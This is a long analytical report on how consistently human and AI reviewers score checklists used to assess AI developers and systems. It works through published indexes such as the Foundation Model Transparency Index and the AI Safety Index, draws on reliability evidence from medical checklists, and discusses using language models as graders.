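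A team with a fixed budget has to choose between more reviewers and more items. Stanford AIMS Lab describes a calculation for this, called a D-study, which divides the error into three parts. Some systems do unusually well on particular items, and this part shrinks as the number of items grows. Some reviewers are unusually generous to particular systems, and this part shrinks only as the number of reviewers grows. The remaining error shrinks with both. Suppose, as an invented example, that the variance between systems is 1 and that the three parts are 2, 0.5 and 6 for a single answer:

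| Design | Answers per system | Reliability for ranking systems |
|---|---|---|
| **20 items, 1 reviewer** | 20 | 0.53 |
| **60 items, 1 reviewer** | 60 | 0.61 |
| **20 items, 3 reviewers** | 60 | 0.73 |

The second and third designs need the same number of answers, but adding reviewers raises reliability much more than adding items. With one reviewer, reliability could never exceed 0.67 however long the checklist, because that person would still favour particular systems. If reviewers rarely favoured particular systems but performance varied greatly from item to item, adding items would help more. A pilot study can estimate the variance components before the team commits its budget.

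### What averaging cannot settle

The Spearman-Brown formula assumes that reviewers' errors are independent and cancel out. If reviewers disagree about standards, though, adding more of them doesn't show who is right. Suppose that 60% of qualified reviewers answer yes to an item on safety testing only if an outside organisation has confirmed the tests, while the other 40% accept the developer's own account. For a developer with no outside confirmation, a randomly chosen reviewer answers no 60% of the time. The majority of a panel answers no 65% of the time with three reviewers, 75% with 11 and about 98% with 101.

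The large panel's verdict is highly repeatable, but only because the panel reliably finds the more common standard. If the organisers had recruited from a profession in which the proportions were reversed, an equally large panel would have said yes just as reliably. Averaging numerical scores has a similar problem, since the average may fall between two standards and represent neither. Jafari and colleagues call such averages "arithmetic compromises" and argue that larger panels cannot resolve the disagreement. They are right that a larger panel cannot settle which standard to apply, but it would show how common each standard is. The checklist's owner has to decide whether outside confirmation is necessary and write the decision into the item.

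Nor does averaging remove a mistake that all the reviewers share, such as accepting a university biology exam as a test for dangerous capabilities.

### A workable design

Suppose an organisation wants to test a 20-item yes/no checklist that it will apply to several hundred systems. It could draw 30 systems at random and have four reviewers work in rotating pairs. Each of the six possible pairs would score five systems, so each reviewer would score 15. This gives 600 answer pairs and some evidence about differences between reviewers, which a single fixed pair could not provide. With the correlation of 0.2 used earlier, the 600 answer pairs carry about as much information as 125 unrelated ones, and a kappa of 0.70 would have a margin of error of roughly 0.13 if the answers were balanced. Four reviewers are still too few to estimate precisely how much severity varies.

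For graded answers, or items where most answers are the same, simulation works better than a formula. *A comprehensive guide to study the agreement and reliability* uses simulation to plan a study with a three-level scale and between five and eight observers. The researcher assumes a level of agreement and a mix of answers, generates many artificial datasets and counts how often the interval is narrow enough. The simulation can also include clustering within systems.

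The random sample should come with a second group of borderline systems, because a random sample may contain mostly easy cases. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used both kinds of group in a study of AI agents that operate phones. Two people labelled the agents' actions as safe, unsafe or a failure to do anything useful. Kappa was 0.78 (interval 0.69 to 0.87) for 158 representative actions and 0.75 (interval 0.57 to 0.91) for 40 borderline ones. The kappas are close, but the second interval is too wide to show that the borderline actions were equally easy to label. The two groups should be reported separately, because combining them would make the overall figure unrepresentative.

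Reviewers should score independently and without seeing earlier results. In Tang and colleagues' study, two people scored without seeing the models' names, the reference labels, the automated scores or each other's answers, and both could flag ambiguous cases. Ansari dated and sealed the first set of ratings before receiving the second, and had already chosen how to weight kappa. A reviewer of a company's safety report will usually know which company wrote it, but the organisers can still hide its previous scores and the other reviewer's answers.

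It also helps to have each reviewer rate a few systems twice. Granqvist and colleagues repeated five of their 30 questions and found that experts gave the same rating as before 82% of the time, with a weighted kappa of 0.69. If reviewers often change their own ratings, some of the disagreement between them probably comes from carelessness or uncertainty rather than different standards. Five repeated questions are too few for a precise estimate, but they add little work.

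The organisers should keep every original answer in its own row, with the system, item, reviewer, date, reason and evidence, and should record "not applicable" and "cannot tell" separately. They should put any answer agreed after discussion in a new column, so that it doesn't overwrite the originals. Anyone can then use the file to produce the four cells for each item, compare reviewers' severity, resample whole systems or calculate a different coefficient.

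None of these calculations is possible without each reviewer's individual scores. *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* (Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid, 2026) describes a panel at a global bank that scored ten platforms for building AI agents from 1 to 10 on nine dimensions. The bank kept only the averages, so Ali and colleagues could not calculate how closely the panel members had agreed. Two of the platforms, Writer and Letta, scored 63.0 and 61.7 out of 90, and nobody can tell whether that gap is larger than the differences between panel members' scores.

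## How closely do reviewers agree in published assessments of AI developers and systems?

The Foundation Model Transparency Index publishes unusually full data on how closely reviewers agree when scoring a yes/no checklist. Its team scored every item twice in all three editions, and the two scores matched 85.2% of the time in 2023, 85.3% in 2024 and 89.4% in 2025. Other prominent assessments publish much less about their reviewers' consistency, and some used procedures that could not have measured it.

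### Three editions with every item scored twice

In 2023, two researchers from the team independently scored each of ten companies on 100 items. For each item, they recorded a 0 or a 1, their source and a written justification. They disagreed on 148 of the 1,000 pairs of scores, generally because one had overlooked relevant information or because they interpreted the item slightly differently. They settled each disagreement by discussion.

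*The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) kept the same 100 items but scored 14 companies using the companies' own reports. For 2025, Wan and colleagues replaced or revised 91 of the items and scored 13 companies, seven using their own reports and six using reports the team compiled.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Companies** | 10 | 14 | 13 |
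| **Answer pairs** | 1,000 | 1,400 | 1,300 |
| **Disagreements** | 148 | 206 | 138 |
| **Observed agreement** | 85.2% | 85.3% | 89.4% |
| **Cohen's kappa** | 0.67 | about 0.70 (estimate) | about 0.77 (estimate) |
| **Average final score** | 37 | 58 | 41 |

The team reported the first kappa. The other two are estimates, because kappa depends on how often the reviewers said yes in their first answers, and the published averages come from the final scores.

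For 2023, a reader can work backwards to the yes rate. An observed agreement of 0.852 and a kappa of 0.67 imply an expected agreement of (0.852 − 0.67) / (1 − 0.67), or 0.55. If both reviewers said yes equally often, at a rate p, then p² + (1 − p)² = 0.55, which gives a yes rate of about 34%. (The equation's other solution, 66%, doesn't fit an average score of 37.)

At that rate, both reviewers said yes in about 266 of the 1,000 pairs and both said no in about 586. Positive agreement was therefore about 0.78, meaning that when one reviewer awarded a point, the other refused it more than a fifth of the time. Negative agreement was about 0.89.

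The final scores contained about 370 yeses, including ten that companies gained later by contesting their scores. Given the earlier counts, the team must have turned roughly 94 of the 148 disagreements into yeses during discussion, although rounding in the published figures allows anything from about 80 to 110. That fits the team's explanation, since a reviewer who has missed a document will usually agree to a yes once a colleague produces it.

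For 2024, kappa is about 0.70 if the yes rate was between 42% and 58%, which it probably was. For 2025, kappa would be about 0.78 if the first answers had the same yes rate as the final scores, 41%. The first yes rate was probably lower, because scores rose by an average of 9.71 points after companies responded. That average probably covers only the seven companies that wrote their own reports, because scores are whole numbers and a total of 68 points gives 9.71 for seven companies, while no whole-number total gives it for thirteen. In that case, the first yes rate was about 35% and kappa about 0.77.

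All three kappas are probably somewhat too high, because they pool items companies nearly always fail with items they often pass. In 2023, there were 18 of the 100 items on which no company scored a point.

### What the rise in 2025 can show

Agreement rose by 4.1 percentage points between 2024 and 2025, but the rise could be due to chance. Its margin of error would be only 2.5 points if all the answer pairs were unrelated. However, each company contributes 100 pairs, and a correlation of just 0.02 between disagreements about the same company would widen the margin to 4.3 points, which is larger than the rise.

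The task also changed, so even if the rise is real, it doesn't show that reviewers became more consistent at the same task. Of the items used in 2025, 55 were new, 36 were altered and nine were unchanged. Wan and colleagues made several items stricter and more specific. Companies used to earn a point for any clear description of several capabilities, even an incomplete one. They now have to list the capabilities they specifically optimised in the later stages of training. An evaluation now counts as reproducible only if the company has released the code and prompts. These changes leave reviewers less to interpret, so they may well explain part of the rise.

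The companies changed too. A comparison limited to the items and companies present in both years would cover nine of each, or 81 answer pairs per year. Each year's figure would have a margin of error of about seven points, which is too wide to detect a change of four points.

Some of the 2025 companies also disclosed so little that reviewers had little to disagree about. Midjourney and Mistral scored 0 out of 34 on the items about the data, computing power and other resources behind their models, and Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI scored at most 3. But low disclosure can't be the whole explanation, because the 2023 companies were about as secretive and agreement that year was only 85.2%.

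The 2023 and 2024 editions are easier to compare because they used the same items and the same standard for earning a point. Bommasani and colleagues expected company-written reports to make scoring less subjective, but agreement barely changed. One possible reason is that the reports gave partial information where there had been none. Reviewers can easily score missing information as a no, but they have to judge whether partial information earns a point. Only eight companies appeared in both editions, so the result doesn't prove that better evidence made no difference.

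In all three editions the scorers belonged to the team that ran the Index. Outsiders using the same written items might agree less, because they wouldn't share the team's unwritten understanding of what each item was for. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that future editions could use separate scorers to make the results more reproducible.

### Errors that double scoring misses

Companies saw their scores before publication, which gave the team another check. In 2023, eight companies contested a total of 70 scores and gained ten points overall. They could cite only information that was already public, so these gains came from corrections, not new disclosures. In later editions, companies could also publish new information during the process. The increase of 9.71 points in 2025 therefore combines corrections with new disclosures and is not a measure of reviewer error.

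This check mainly corrects scores that are too low, because a company has a strong reason to contest a "no" it thinks is wrong but little reason to give back a point it didn't earn. It also benefits participating companies more than others. AI21 Labs, which makes language models for businesses, gained 19 points during the 2025 response period.

The 2025 team also tested how much evidence its own search had missed. For the six companies that submitted no report, Wan and colleagues had an AI agent search the same kinds of sources as the human team:

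| | Average items per company | Range |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent found relevant information that the humans had missed** | 13 | 8 to 17 |
| **Humans found relevant information that the agent had missed** | 8 | 4 to 16 |

The agent did best on items about how people use a model, where the information is scattered across many pages. The humans did better on items about how a company built its model, which usually require close reading of a few long documents. Some of what the agent found only looked relevant, so experts had to check all of it.

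The team combined both sets of findings before scoring. Without the agent, both reviewers would have worked from the same incomplete report. Not every missing piece of information would have changed a score, but there were 13 per company, more than the average of 10.6 items on which the reviewers disagreed.

### Second readers who saw the first answer

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 AI agents using 45 fields for each, or 1,350 in total. At least one other annotator reviewed every entry. The team found discrepancies in 37 fields and resolved them by discussion.

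Staufer and colleagues describe the second person as independently reviewing the annotations, not filling in the same fields from scratch, so the 2.7% discrepancy rate doesn't measure how often two people would disagree if they filled in the fields separately. Most entries are also short text, averaging 14 words where there was anything to report. Two people filling in a blank form might describe an agent's safeguards quite differently, yet each might accept the other's description as accurate.

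Review is an especially weak check on the Index's main finding, that developers publish little about safety. The annotators found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety-related fields. A second reader can check a cited claim by opening the source, but can check a "None found" entry only by repeating the search. A blind second search of even a sample of these fields would test the finding better than a review of all of them.

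Seven annotators each covered certain categories of field across all the agents. This makes comparisons between agents fairer, because the same person's standards apply to each of them. But if the person covering safety gave up searching sooner than the person covering product details, safety would look more neglected for every agent. To reduce errors, the team used a language model with web search to screen entries and gave developers four weeks to make corrections, although only four of the 30 provided substantive comments.

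The evaluation of frontier safety frameworks by Stelling and colleagues also relied on review instead of double scoring. The researchers scored 12 companies against 65 criteria on a seven-level scale from 0% to 100%. They acknowledge that the boundary between "partially addressed" (25%) and "moderately addressed" (50%) isn't always sharp, and that "reasonable evaluators might disagree" about ambiguous passages.

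To limit the problem, they revised the scores until few disagreements remained. This probably improved the scores, but the revised scores can't show how consistent the reviewers were initially.

Stelling and colleagues' stronger safeguard is to publish the supporting quotations, their reasoning and suggestions for improvement for all 780 scores, more than 100,000 words in total. A reader who doubts a score can see which passage it depends on. This is particularly useful for G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates that came third, because the evaluators' organisation, SaferAI, had helped to write G42's framework.

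### Letter grades from a confidential panel

The Summer 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) relies much more on expert judgement. The institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators in six domains. Seven experts read the evidence and gave each company a letter grade for each domain they covered. The institute converted the letters to numbers, averaged the experts' grades within each domain and then averaged the domains. Anthropic came first with 2.66 (a C+) and Mistral last with 0.33 (an F).

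The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't calculate how closely the experts agreed. An average of 2.0 could come from two Cs or from an A and an F.

The Future of Life Institute set no fixed weights for the indicators within a domain. One expert might base a grade for current harms mainly on safety benchmarks, while another might give most weight to military use. They could agree on every fact about a company and still give it very different grades. The institute acknowledges a tension between expert discretion and consistent grading. With the individual grades, a reader could see how large the differences were, but not whether they came from different weights or different readings of the evidence.

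Not every expert graded every domain, which makes comparisons between domains risky. The highest grade for existential safety (preparation for extreme risks from future AI) was a D+, while the highest for information sharing was a B+. Companies may well be worse at existential safety, but the experts who graded it may also have been stricter. Comparisons between companies within a domain are safer, provided the same experts graded all of them.

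One domain allows a rough comparison with another team's work. For safety frameworks, the Future of Life Institute used a set of indicators that SaferAI had developed and drew on SaferAI's evidence, but left the grading to its own panel. Five companies appear in both assessments:

| | Overall score, Stelling and colleagues | Safety frameworks grade, Future of Life Institute |
|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | 34% | B- |
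| **OpenAI** | 33% | C+ |
| **Meta** | 21% | C- |
| **Google DeepMind** | 20% | C |
| **xAI** | 16% | D |

The order is the same except for Meta and Google DeepMind, which were only one percentage point apart in the SaferAI evaluation. This is mildly encouraging, but the two assessments aren't independent because they share evidence. They also cover different periods. Stelling and colleagues scored Anthropic's policy from May 2025, while the panel's evidence ran to June 2026, after Anthropic had replaced that policy.

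Stelling and colleagues noted that other assessments, including an earlier edition of the AI Safety Index, ranked Google DeepMind above Meta. They attribute this to scope, since those assessments also cover things like research output, whereas theirs covers only written frameworks. Scope is a reasonable explanation for differences in overall rankings, but a weaker one for the reversal in the table above, because both columns are about frameworks. Changes to the documents, different weights or ordinary disagreement between reviewers might explain the reversal, but the published grades aren't enough to tell which.

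### Agreement on four metrics out of 809

Some assessments measure agreement properly, but only for a small part of the work. Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026), in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, tested ten language models for behaviours that might help or harm users, such as encouraging emotional dependence. They used 809 metrics and 48,540 simulated conversations, and an AI judge decided whether the model had passed each metric. The judge and human experts rated single conversations, which is related to assessing a developer or a whole system but is not the same task.

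Nineteen outside experts reviewed conversations for 18 of the metrics. Groups of four or five experts rated the same conversations for only four metrics, with nine conversations per metric. Pairs of experts gave the same answer 44.4% to 73.3% of the time, depending on the metric, and Krippendorff's alpha ranged from 0.121 to 0.538. Agreement was lowest on whether the model had helped a learner work step by step towards their own solution.

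These percentages aren't directly comparable with those of the Transparency Index because the experts must have had more than two options. If they had chosen only between pass and fail, 44.4% agreement would have produced a negative alpha. The alphas account for the extra options and are still low, but they are very imprecise because there were only nine conversations per metric.

The AI judge matched the experts' majority verdict in 83.3% of the reviewed cases, with a kappa of 0.667. A majority verdict doesn't show how many experts dissented. When five experts split three to two, a judge that matches the majority still disagrees with two of them. These figures therefore don't establish that the judge is more reliable than the experts, who often disagreed with each other. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues suggest that some metrics may be inherently contentious.

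The experts also assessed whether the sample conversations tested the metrics adequately. They said yes in 20 of 33 assessments, were unsure in ten and said no in three. They could have agreed perfectly on whether a model had passed and still had these doubts about the conversations.

The four metrics make up about half a percent of the benchmark, and the authors do not describe choosing them to represent the other 805. The results are a good reason to expect disagreement on similar metrics, but they can't be used to estimate agreement across the whole benchmark.

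### What an outsider can check

An outsider who wants to know whether an assessment is consistent can use a published agreement figure or score some of the evidence again. The five assessments differ in how far they allow either:

| | Published information about consistency | Published material to score again |
|---|---|---|
| **Wan and colleagues** | Agreement over all 1,300 answer pairs | A report on each company's disclosures |
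| **Staufer and colleagues** | Number of discrepancies found in review | All annotations, with archived web sources |
| **Stelling and colleagues** | An account of the review process | Quotations and reasons for all 780 scores |
| **Future of Life Institute** | Average grades only | Evidence sheets and company survey answers |
| **Archiwaranguprok and colleagues** | Agreement on four metrics | Conversation transcripts |

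Only the Transparency Index has an agreement figure for a whole yes/no checklist. That figure is an overall percentage, so it doesn't show whether the disagreements were spread evenly or concentrated in a few items or companies. Publishing both reviewers' original answers would let readers check.

The framework evaluation would be the easiest for outsiders to test, because the frameworks and criteria are public and every score has a stated reason. Two outsiders could pick 78 of the 780 scored items at random and score them before reading the published scores. If they agreed with the published scores 80% of the time, the margin of error would be about nine percentage points, or more if disagreements clustered by company.

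Outsiders could also grade the AI Safety Index's evidence sheets, but they could compare their grades only with the panel's averages. The institute could fix much of this without naming anyone by publishing how many experts graded each domain and their highest and lowest grades.

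## Do training and clearer wording make reviewers agree more?

Long training that produces written decision rules probably helps reviewers agree, while short sessions have made little measurable difference. The best evidence comes from checklists for medical prediction and imaging research, where reviewers score published papers rather than AI developers. There is less direct evidence on clearer wording, because researchers seldom test two versions of the same item.

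### Training with a manual of decision rules

PROBAST, the bias checklist for studies of predictive models, has twenty questions in four domains: participants, predictors, outcome and analysis. Reviewers rate the risk of bias in each domain as low, high or unclear, and the worst of the four ratings becomes the overall rating.

*Inter-Rater Agreement in Assessing Risk of Bias in Melanoma Prediction Studies* reports an experiment in which six reviewers, all new to PROBAST, rated 42 studies of models that predict who will develop melanoma, a skin cancer. They first rated 20 randomly chosen studies using only the published guidance. They then went through every item together, discussed their disagreements about those 20 studies for eight hours, and based a manual of rules on their decisions. After that, they independently rated the other 22.

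For the overall rating, AC1 across all six reviewers rose by 0.405, from 0.071 to 0.476 (the 95% interval for the rise is 0.149 to 0.630). It also rose significantly for outcome and analysis, but hardly changed for participants and predictors. The next table gives averages over the 15 possible pairs of reviewers, before and after training:

| | Matching ratings | AC1 | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
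| **Participants** | 53% → 62% | 0.36 → 0.46 | 0.17 → 0.40 |
| **Predictors** | 47% → 49% | 0.28 → 0.30 | 0.02 → 0.17 |
| **Outcome** | 64% → 81% | 0.53 → 0.78 | 0.18 → 0.31 |
| **Analysis** | 40% → 52% | 0.14 → 0.30 | 0.13 → 0.29 |
| **Overall** | 38% → 61% | 0.10 → 0.47 | 0.13 → 0.26 |

Even after training, a typical pair gave different overall ratings to nearly four studies in ten.

The size of the improvement depends on which coefficient is used. Kappa for the overall rating rose by only 0.13. Kappa rose most in the participants domain, where the change in AC1 was not significant. In the outcome domain, 68% of ratings were "low" before training and 85% were afterwards. Reviewers answering at random at those rates would have agreed 52% to 57% of the time before training and 73% to 74% afterwards. The shift toward "low" ratings could therefore explain most of the 17-point rise in agreement.

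Two of the six reviewers account for much of the improvement in agreement on the overall rating. Their AC1 with the group's final decisions rose from −0.31 and −0.26 before training to 0.54 and 0.39 afterwards, while the other four reviewers improved by only 0.15 to 0.23. Training may therefore help most by correcting a few people who have misunderstood the checklist, although one of these two reviewers agreed less with the group's decisions after training in three of the four domains.

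The experiment had no untrained control group, so some of the improvement may have come from the practice each reviewer got by rating 20 earlier studies. The second set of studies may also have been easier, though random selection makes a large difference less likely. The reviewers had also helped write the rules they applied. Six newcomers given only the manual might have agreed less, because they would have missed the discussions behind it. The researchers warn that another group could be "calibrated" differently, and so agree well internally but reach different ratings.

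### Short sessions and settled habits

Two studies of shorter training found no clear benefit. Both concern radiomics, in which researchers extract numerical features from medical scans, usually to build predictive models. *Reproducibility of methodological radiomics score (METRICS)* (Akinci D'Antonoli, Cavallo and colleagues, 2025) tested a checklist of 30 weighted items that scores a paper's methods as a percentage. Three trained and three untrained reviewers each scored the same 34 papers. The training was a one-hour session on three practice papers, which the reviewers had scored beforehand.

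An older checklist, the Radiomics Quality Score, has 16 items and a maximum of 36 points. In *Reproducibility of radiomics quality score*, Akinci D'Antonoli, Cavallo and colleagues (2023) had two groups of three reviewers apply it to 33 papers. One group first received brief instruction on a single paper.

| | Training | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| **PROBAST** (AC1, same six reviewers) | Item-by-item review, eight hours on 20 rated studies, written manual | 0.071 | 0.476 |
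| **METRICS** (ICC, two groups of three) | One hour on three papers | 0.393 | 0.433 |
| **Radiomics Quality Score** (ICC, two groups of three) | Brief instruction on one paper | 0.549 | 0.301 |

The radiomics results don't support the common assumption that an introductory session is enough. The psychiatrists who rated mental health responses had also practised together, for 90 minutes, and still agreed poorly. But the radiomics results don't show that short training is useless or harmful. With three reviewers per group, the intervals are very wide (0.13 to 0.67 for the trained METRICS group), and one unusual reviewer could have caused either difference.

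The PROBAST reviewers had more training, and of a different kind, in which they discussed their own disagreements and wrote down how to settle them. This could plausibly explain the better result, but the three studies differ in too many ways to confirm it.

Both radiomics studies also measured how consistent individual reviewers were over time. Nine other reviewers scored 17 papers twice, at least a month apart. For METRICS, six reviewers had ICCs between their first and second scores of 0.74 to 0.99. For the Radiomics Quality Score, two experienced reviewers had 0.91 and 0.99, and a less experienced one had 0.52. Most of these figures are far higher than the agreement between different people. (The METRICS comparison is slightly flattering, because it sets an ICC for consistency beside an ICC for agreement.)

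Most reviewers therefore seem to interpret the items consistently, but differently from their colleagues. Asking them to be more careful won't help much. They need to find out where they differ, which they may not notice by themselves. In a survey after the METRICS scoring, at least three quarters of the reviewers called 27 of the 30 items very clear, but only five items had high agreement.

### Why other teams report ICCs near 0.96

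Other teams report almost perfect reliability with the same checklists. In *Quality appraisal of radiomics-based studies on chondrosarcoma*, Gitto, Cuocolo and colleagues (2025) had three readers score 18 papers on this bone cancer. They report ICCs of 0.961 for METRICS and 0.975 for the Radiomics Quality Score. In *Evaluating the quality of radiomics-based studies for endometrial cancer*, Russo, Bottazzi and colleagues (2024) report ICCs of 0.959 for METRICS and 0.897 for the Radiomics Quality Score, with four readers and 30 papers. Both teams conclude that the checklists are reliable.

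Part of the difference comes from how the ICCs were calculated. Gitto and colleagues publish every reader's total for every paper, and recalculating from those totals gives single-reader ICCs of about 0.89 and 0.93. The paper describes its published ICCs as single-reader figures, but they match the reliability of the three readers' average score.

The papers in the chondrosarcoma study also varied more. Their METRICS scores ran from 37% to 95%, and their average scores had a standard deviation of about 15 points, compared with 11 in the METRICS reliability study. If the papers had been as similar as those in the reliability study, and the readers had still differed from each other as much as they did, the single-reader ICC would have been roughly 0.7. The wider spread therefore explains some of the gap between 0.89 and 0.4, but the chondrosarcoma readers' scores were also much closer to each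 other than those of the readers in the reliability study.

Shared habits are a likely reason. The three readers had an introductory session together, and two of them had also worked on both reliability studies. One of Russo and colleagues' four readers belonged to the METRICS steering committee, and all four trained together. Like the Transparency Index's scorers, they may share an understanding of the items that isn't in the text.

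The scoring may also not have been fully independent. On 11 of the 18 chondrosarcoma papers, at least two readers gave the same METRICS total to one decimal place. Because the items have different weights, identical totals usually mean identical answers to all 30. Gitto and colleagues say the readers worked independently, and experienced colleagues might match that often, but contact during scoring would produce the same pattern. One reader also scored four of his own papers. Russo and colleagues settled differences within each pair of readers. Their description doesn't rule out that they calculated the ICC from the settled scores, which would inflate it.

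Published agreement figures may also be too high if teams that agreed poorly were less inclined to report it. Of 44 reviews that used the Radiomics Quality Score, 27 reached scores by consensus, 10 didn't explain how they reached them, and only 7 reported an ICC or kappa.

Agreement therefore depends on the reviewers and the sample as well as the checklist. The most direct evidence comes from the PROBAST experiment, where AC1 for the overall rating before training ranged from −0.265 for one pair of reviewers to 0.873 for another, with the same checklist and the same 20 studies. An organisation that adopts a published safety checklist can't assume that its own reviewers will match the published agreement, so it has to measure how well they agree.

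### Rewriting a vague item

Many scoring guides define one vague term with another. On Stelling and colleagues' scale, for example, a score of 25% requires "limited information" and a score of 50% requires "decent information". Reviewers can memorise these descriptions and still disagree about whether the information they see is limited or decent.

A better item settles the foreseeable disputes in advance. Suppose a checklist asks, "Did the developer arrange adequate external testing before release?" Each reviewer has to decide whether a paid contractor is external, whether any kind of test counts, whether testers may use an earlier version of the model, and whether the developer's word is enough. An anchored version could read:

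| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| **Question** | Did an organisation outside the developer's control test this model for a dangerous capability before public release? |
| **Answer yes if** | A public document names the organisation, the capability and the version tested, and shows that the test came before release. |
| **Outside control** | The developer may pay the organisation but may not own any part of it. |
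| **Where to look** | The model's release report, every document it links to, and the named organisation's website, up to the scoring date. |
| **Evidence** | Copy the passage that supports a yes and record its source. |
| **If you find nothing** | Write "no evidence found" and list the documents you searched. |
| **Borderline case** | The report says that a named firm tested "a near-final version" for hacking skills. Answer yes if the report says what changed before release. Otherwise answer no, because readers can't tell whether the result applies to the released model. |

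Someone else might reasonably decide that paid testers don't count. The checklist's owner should make that choice before scoring starts, so that it doesn't depend on who reviews the developer.

The rule about which documents to check may matter as much as the checklist's wording. *ES-Trace* (Xu, Wang and Tan, 2026) assessed what the documentation of 26 code-writing AI models discloses about 20 ethical topics, such as privacy, wages and emissions. The average score was 1.77 out of 5 based on each model's main information page alone, and 2.82 when the documents that page referred to were included. One model, OLMo 2, went from 0 to 5 on emissions because the figures were in its technical report. Two reviewers with the same standards could easily differ by that much if one of them read only the main page.

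*ES-Trace* also shows how to replace a vague scale with a series of yes/no questions:

1. Does the document mention the topic at all?
2. Does it do more than assert that the topic exists or that someone considered it?
3. Does it specify an object, process or party?
4. Could an outsider identify that object, process or party?
5. Does it provide something checkable, such as a link or a figure?

Xu and colleagues used a six-level scale in which the score is the number of yes answers before the first no, and every yes needs a supporting quotation. Two people independently scored 80 combinations of document and topic and gave exactly the same score to 79% of them. That is encouraging with six possible scores, but Xu and colleagues didn't test a vaguer version, so the result doesn't show how much the questions helped. The Transparency Index's items also became more specific in 2025, but so much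 else changed that its higher agreement doesn't show the effect of clearer wording either.

Precise checklist items can reward whatever is easiest to verify. The five METRICS items with high agreement cover things a reader can mostly look up: whether the researchers followed a published checklist, used data from several centres, checked the model's predicted probabilities, tested the model on outside data and shared their code. The three items that reviewers found hardest to understand require more judgement, including about whether the researchers dealt properly with confounding factors (other differences between patients that could explain the result). A team that kept only the high-agreement items would no longer assess much of what makes a study good or bad.

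The Radiomics Quality Score has the same problem. The 2023 study identifies the items on testing scanners with artificial objects and on cost-effectiveness as the most reproducible. It recommends removing both, because papers almost never include either and the items are weak indicators of quality. Kappa for the cost-effectiveness item was 1 in the untrained group but −0.01 in the trained group, a value that a single yes among 99 answers would produce.

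The anchored safety item has a similar weakness. A developer could get a yes by hiring a named firm for an afternoon of superficial testing, while a developer whose government tester insists on anonymity would get a no. One solution is to keep a second item, such as "Would this testing probably have revealed the capability if the model had it?", have specialists answer it, and report their disagreement separately.

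Whoever rewrites a checklist item should test the new wording on reviewers who didn't help write it. In *Conduct Under Pressure* (2026), a study of how sixty language models behave when users pressure them, an AI system drafted 34 categories for labelling transcripts. Several of the categories later failed a reliability check, and the system's own report said that it could draft such a scheme but not check one.

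### Language models as reviewers

A language model can apply a checklist to hundreds of documents, and it often gives much the same scores when it repeats the task. Xu and colleagues used Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight Google model, set to minimum randomness. When they scored 230 combinations of document and topic twice more, every answer they received matched the original. Granqvist and colleagues ran four models three times each at default settings on answers from a drug discovery assistant. Fleiss' kappa between runs was 0.92 for Claude Opus 4.7, 0.91 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.76 for GPT-5.

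Three runs of one model share the same misunderstandings, so they are closer to one person answering three times than to a panel of three. Granqvist and colleagues took a majority vote over three runs, and the remaining errors were still systematic. Gemini differed from the human majority on completeness for seven of 30 answers and was stricter each time. On clarity of structure, it differed for four answers and was more generous each time. Further runs would probably repeat these errors.

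Models from different companies can also have similar blind spots. Kim and colleagues had scientists assess criticisms of published papers made by human reviewers and by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Two AI reviewers' criticisms overlapped 21% of the time, compared with 3% for two human reviewers. Some of the overlap may reflect the models' shared instructions, which limited each to five criticisms, and two models that make the same criticism may both be right. But the scientists also identified 16 recurring weaknesses in the AI reviewers that the human reviewers didn't share, such as losing track of material spread over several long files, a difficulty that safety reports with appendices also present.

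A model might also favour systems from its own developer. *Conduct Under Pressure* used two models each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI to label conversations, and compared those companies' products. Leaving out each company's labelling models in turn didn't remove the differences between companies. Any organisation that uses a developer's model to score that developer's systems could run the same check.

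#### Models that score safety documents

In *Automated Analysis of Global AI Safety Initiatives*, Semitsu, Kiribuchi and Zenitani (2026) of the Japan AI Safety Institute had five models compare the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda with nine other policy documents. For each of 15 topics, such as red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) and data quality, the models scored how similar the agenda was to each document from 0 to 5. The choice of model substantially changed the results, even with identical instructions.

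Three AI safety researchers scored two of the nine pairs of documents, and the models' scores differed from theirs by between one and two points on average. The three experts all gave the same score in only 8 of 30 cases, and in 11 cases their highest and lowest scores were at least two points apart. Semitsu and colleagues describe this agreement as high, but their published scores suggest it was not. Two experts differed by 0.8 points on average, so the models were further from the experts than the experts were from each other, but by less than high agreement between the experts would imply. Better instructions and stronger models might narrow the gap, because the instructions contained no detailed scoring rules or worked examples, and newer systems have since surpassed the five open-weight models tested.

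Xu and colleagues' more detailed questions produced closer results. On the 80 combinations that both people scored, the model gave exactly the same score as a person 69% of the time, while the two people matched 79% of the time. Weighted kappa was 0.80 between the model and a person and 0.87 between the two people. The difference isn't statistically significant, but its interval runs from 0.19 worse to 0.02 better, so the model could still be noticeably less reliable than a second person. An automatic check confirmed that every quotation the model gave was in the source text, but it couldn't detect evidence the model overlooked.

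#### Small and one-sided tests

Researchers often test AI reviewers against only a few human answers, or on samples that contain almost no failures. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) had a model extract facts from research papers and compared its answers for 30 papers with a human's blind answers. Kappa was 0.89 for whether the researchers had repeated their evaluation, but only five or six papers had done so, and one more disagreement could have lowered it to about 0.79. Kappa was 0.45 for whether a paper identified the exact version of the model it used, a question that depends on what counts as exact.

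On another item, whether the paper stated its number of test items, the human answered yes for all 30 papers and the model agreed on 86.7% of them. The study reports kappa as undefined here, but it is zero because the model answered no four times. The human found no paper that omitted the number, so the test can't show whether the model would notice an omission. Granqvist and colleagues' 30 answers had the same gap, because the human majority never gave the lowest rating for relevance or clarity. A test sample for a safety checklist should include plenty of failures, because they matter most.

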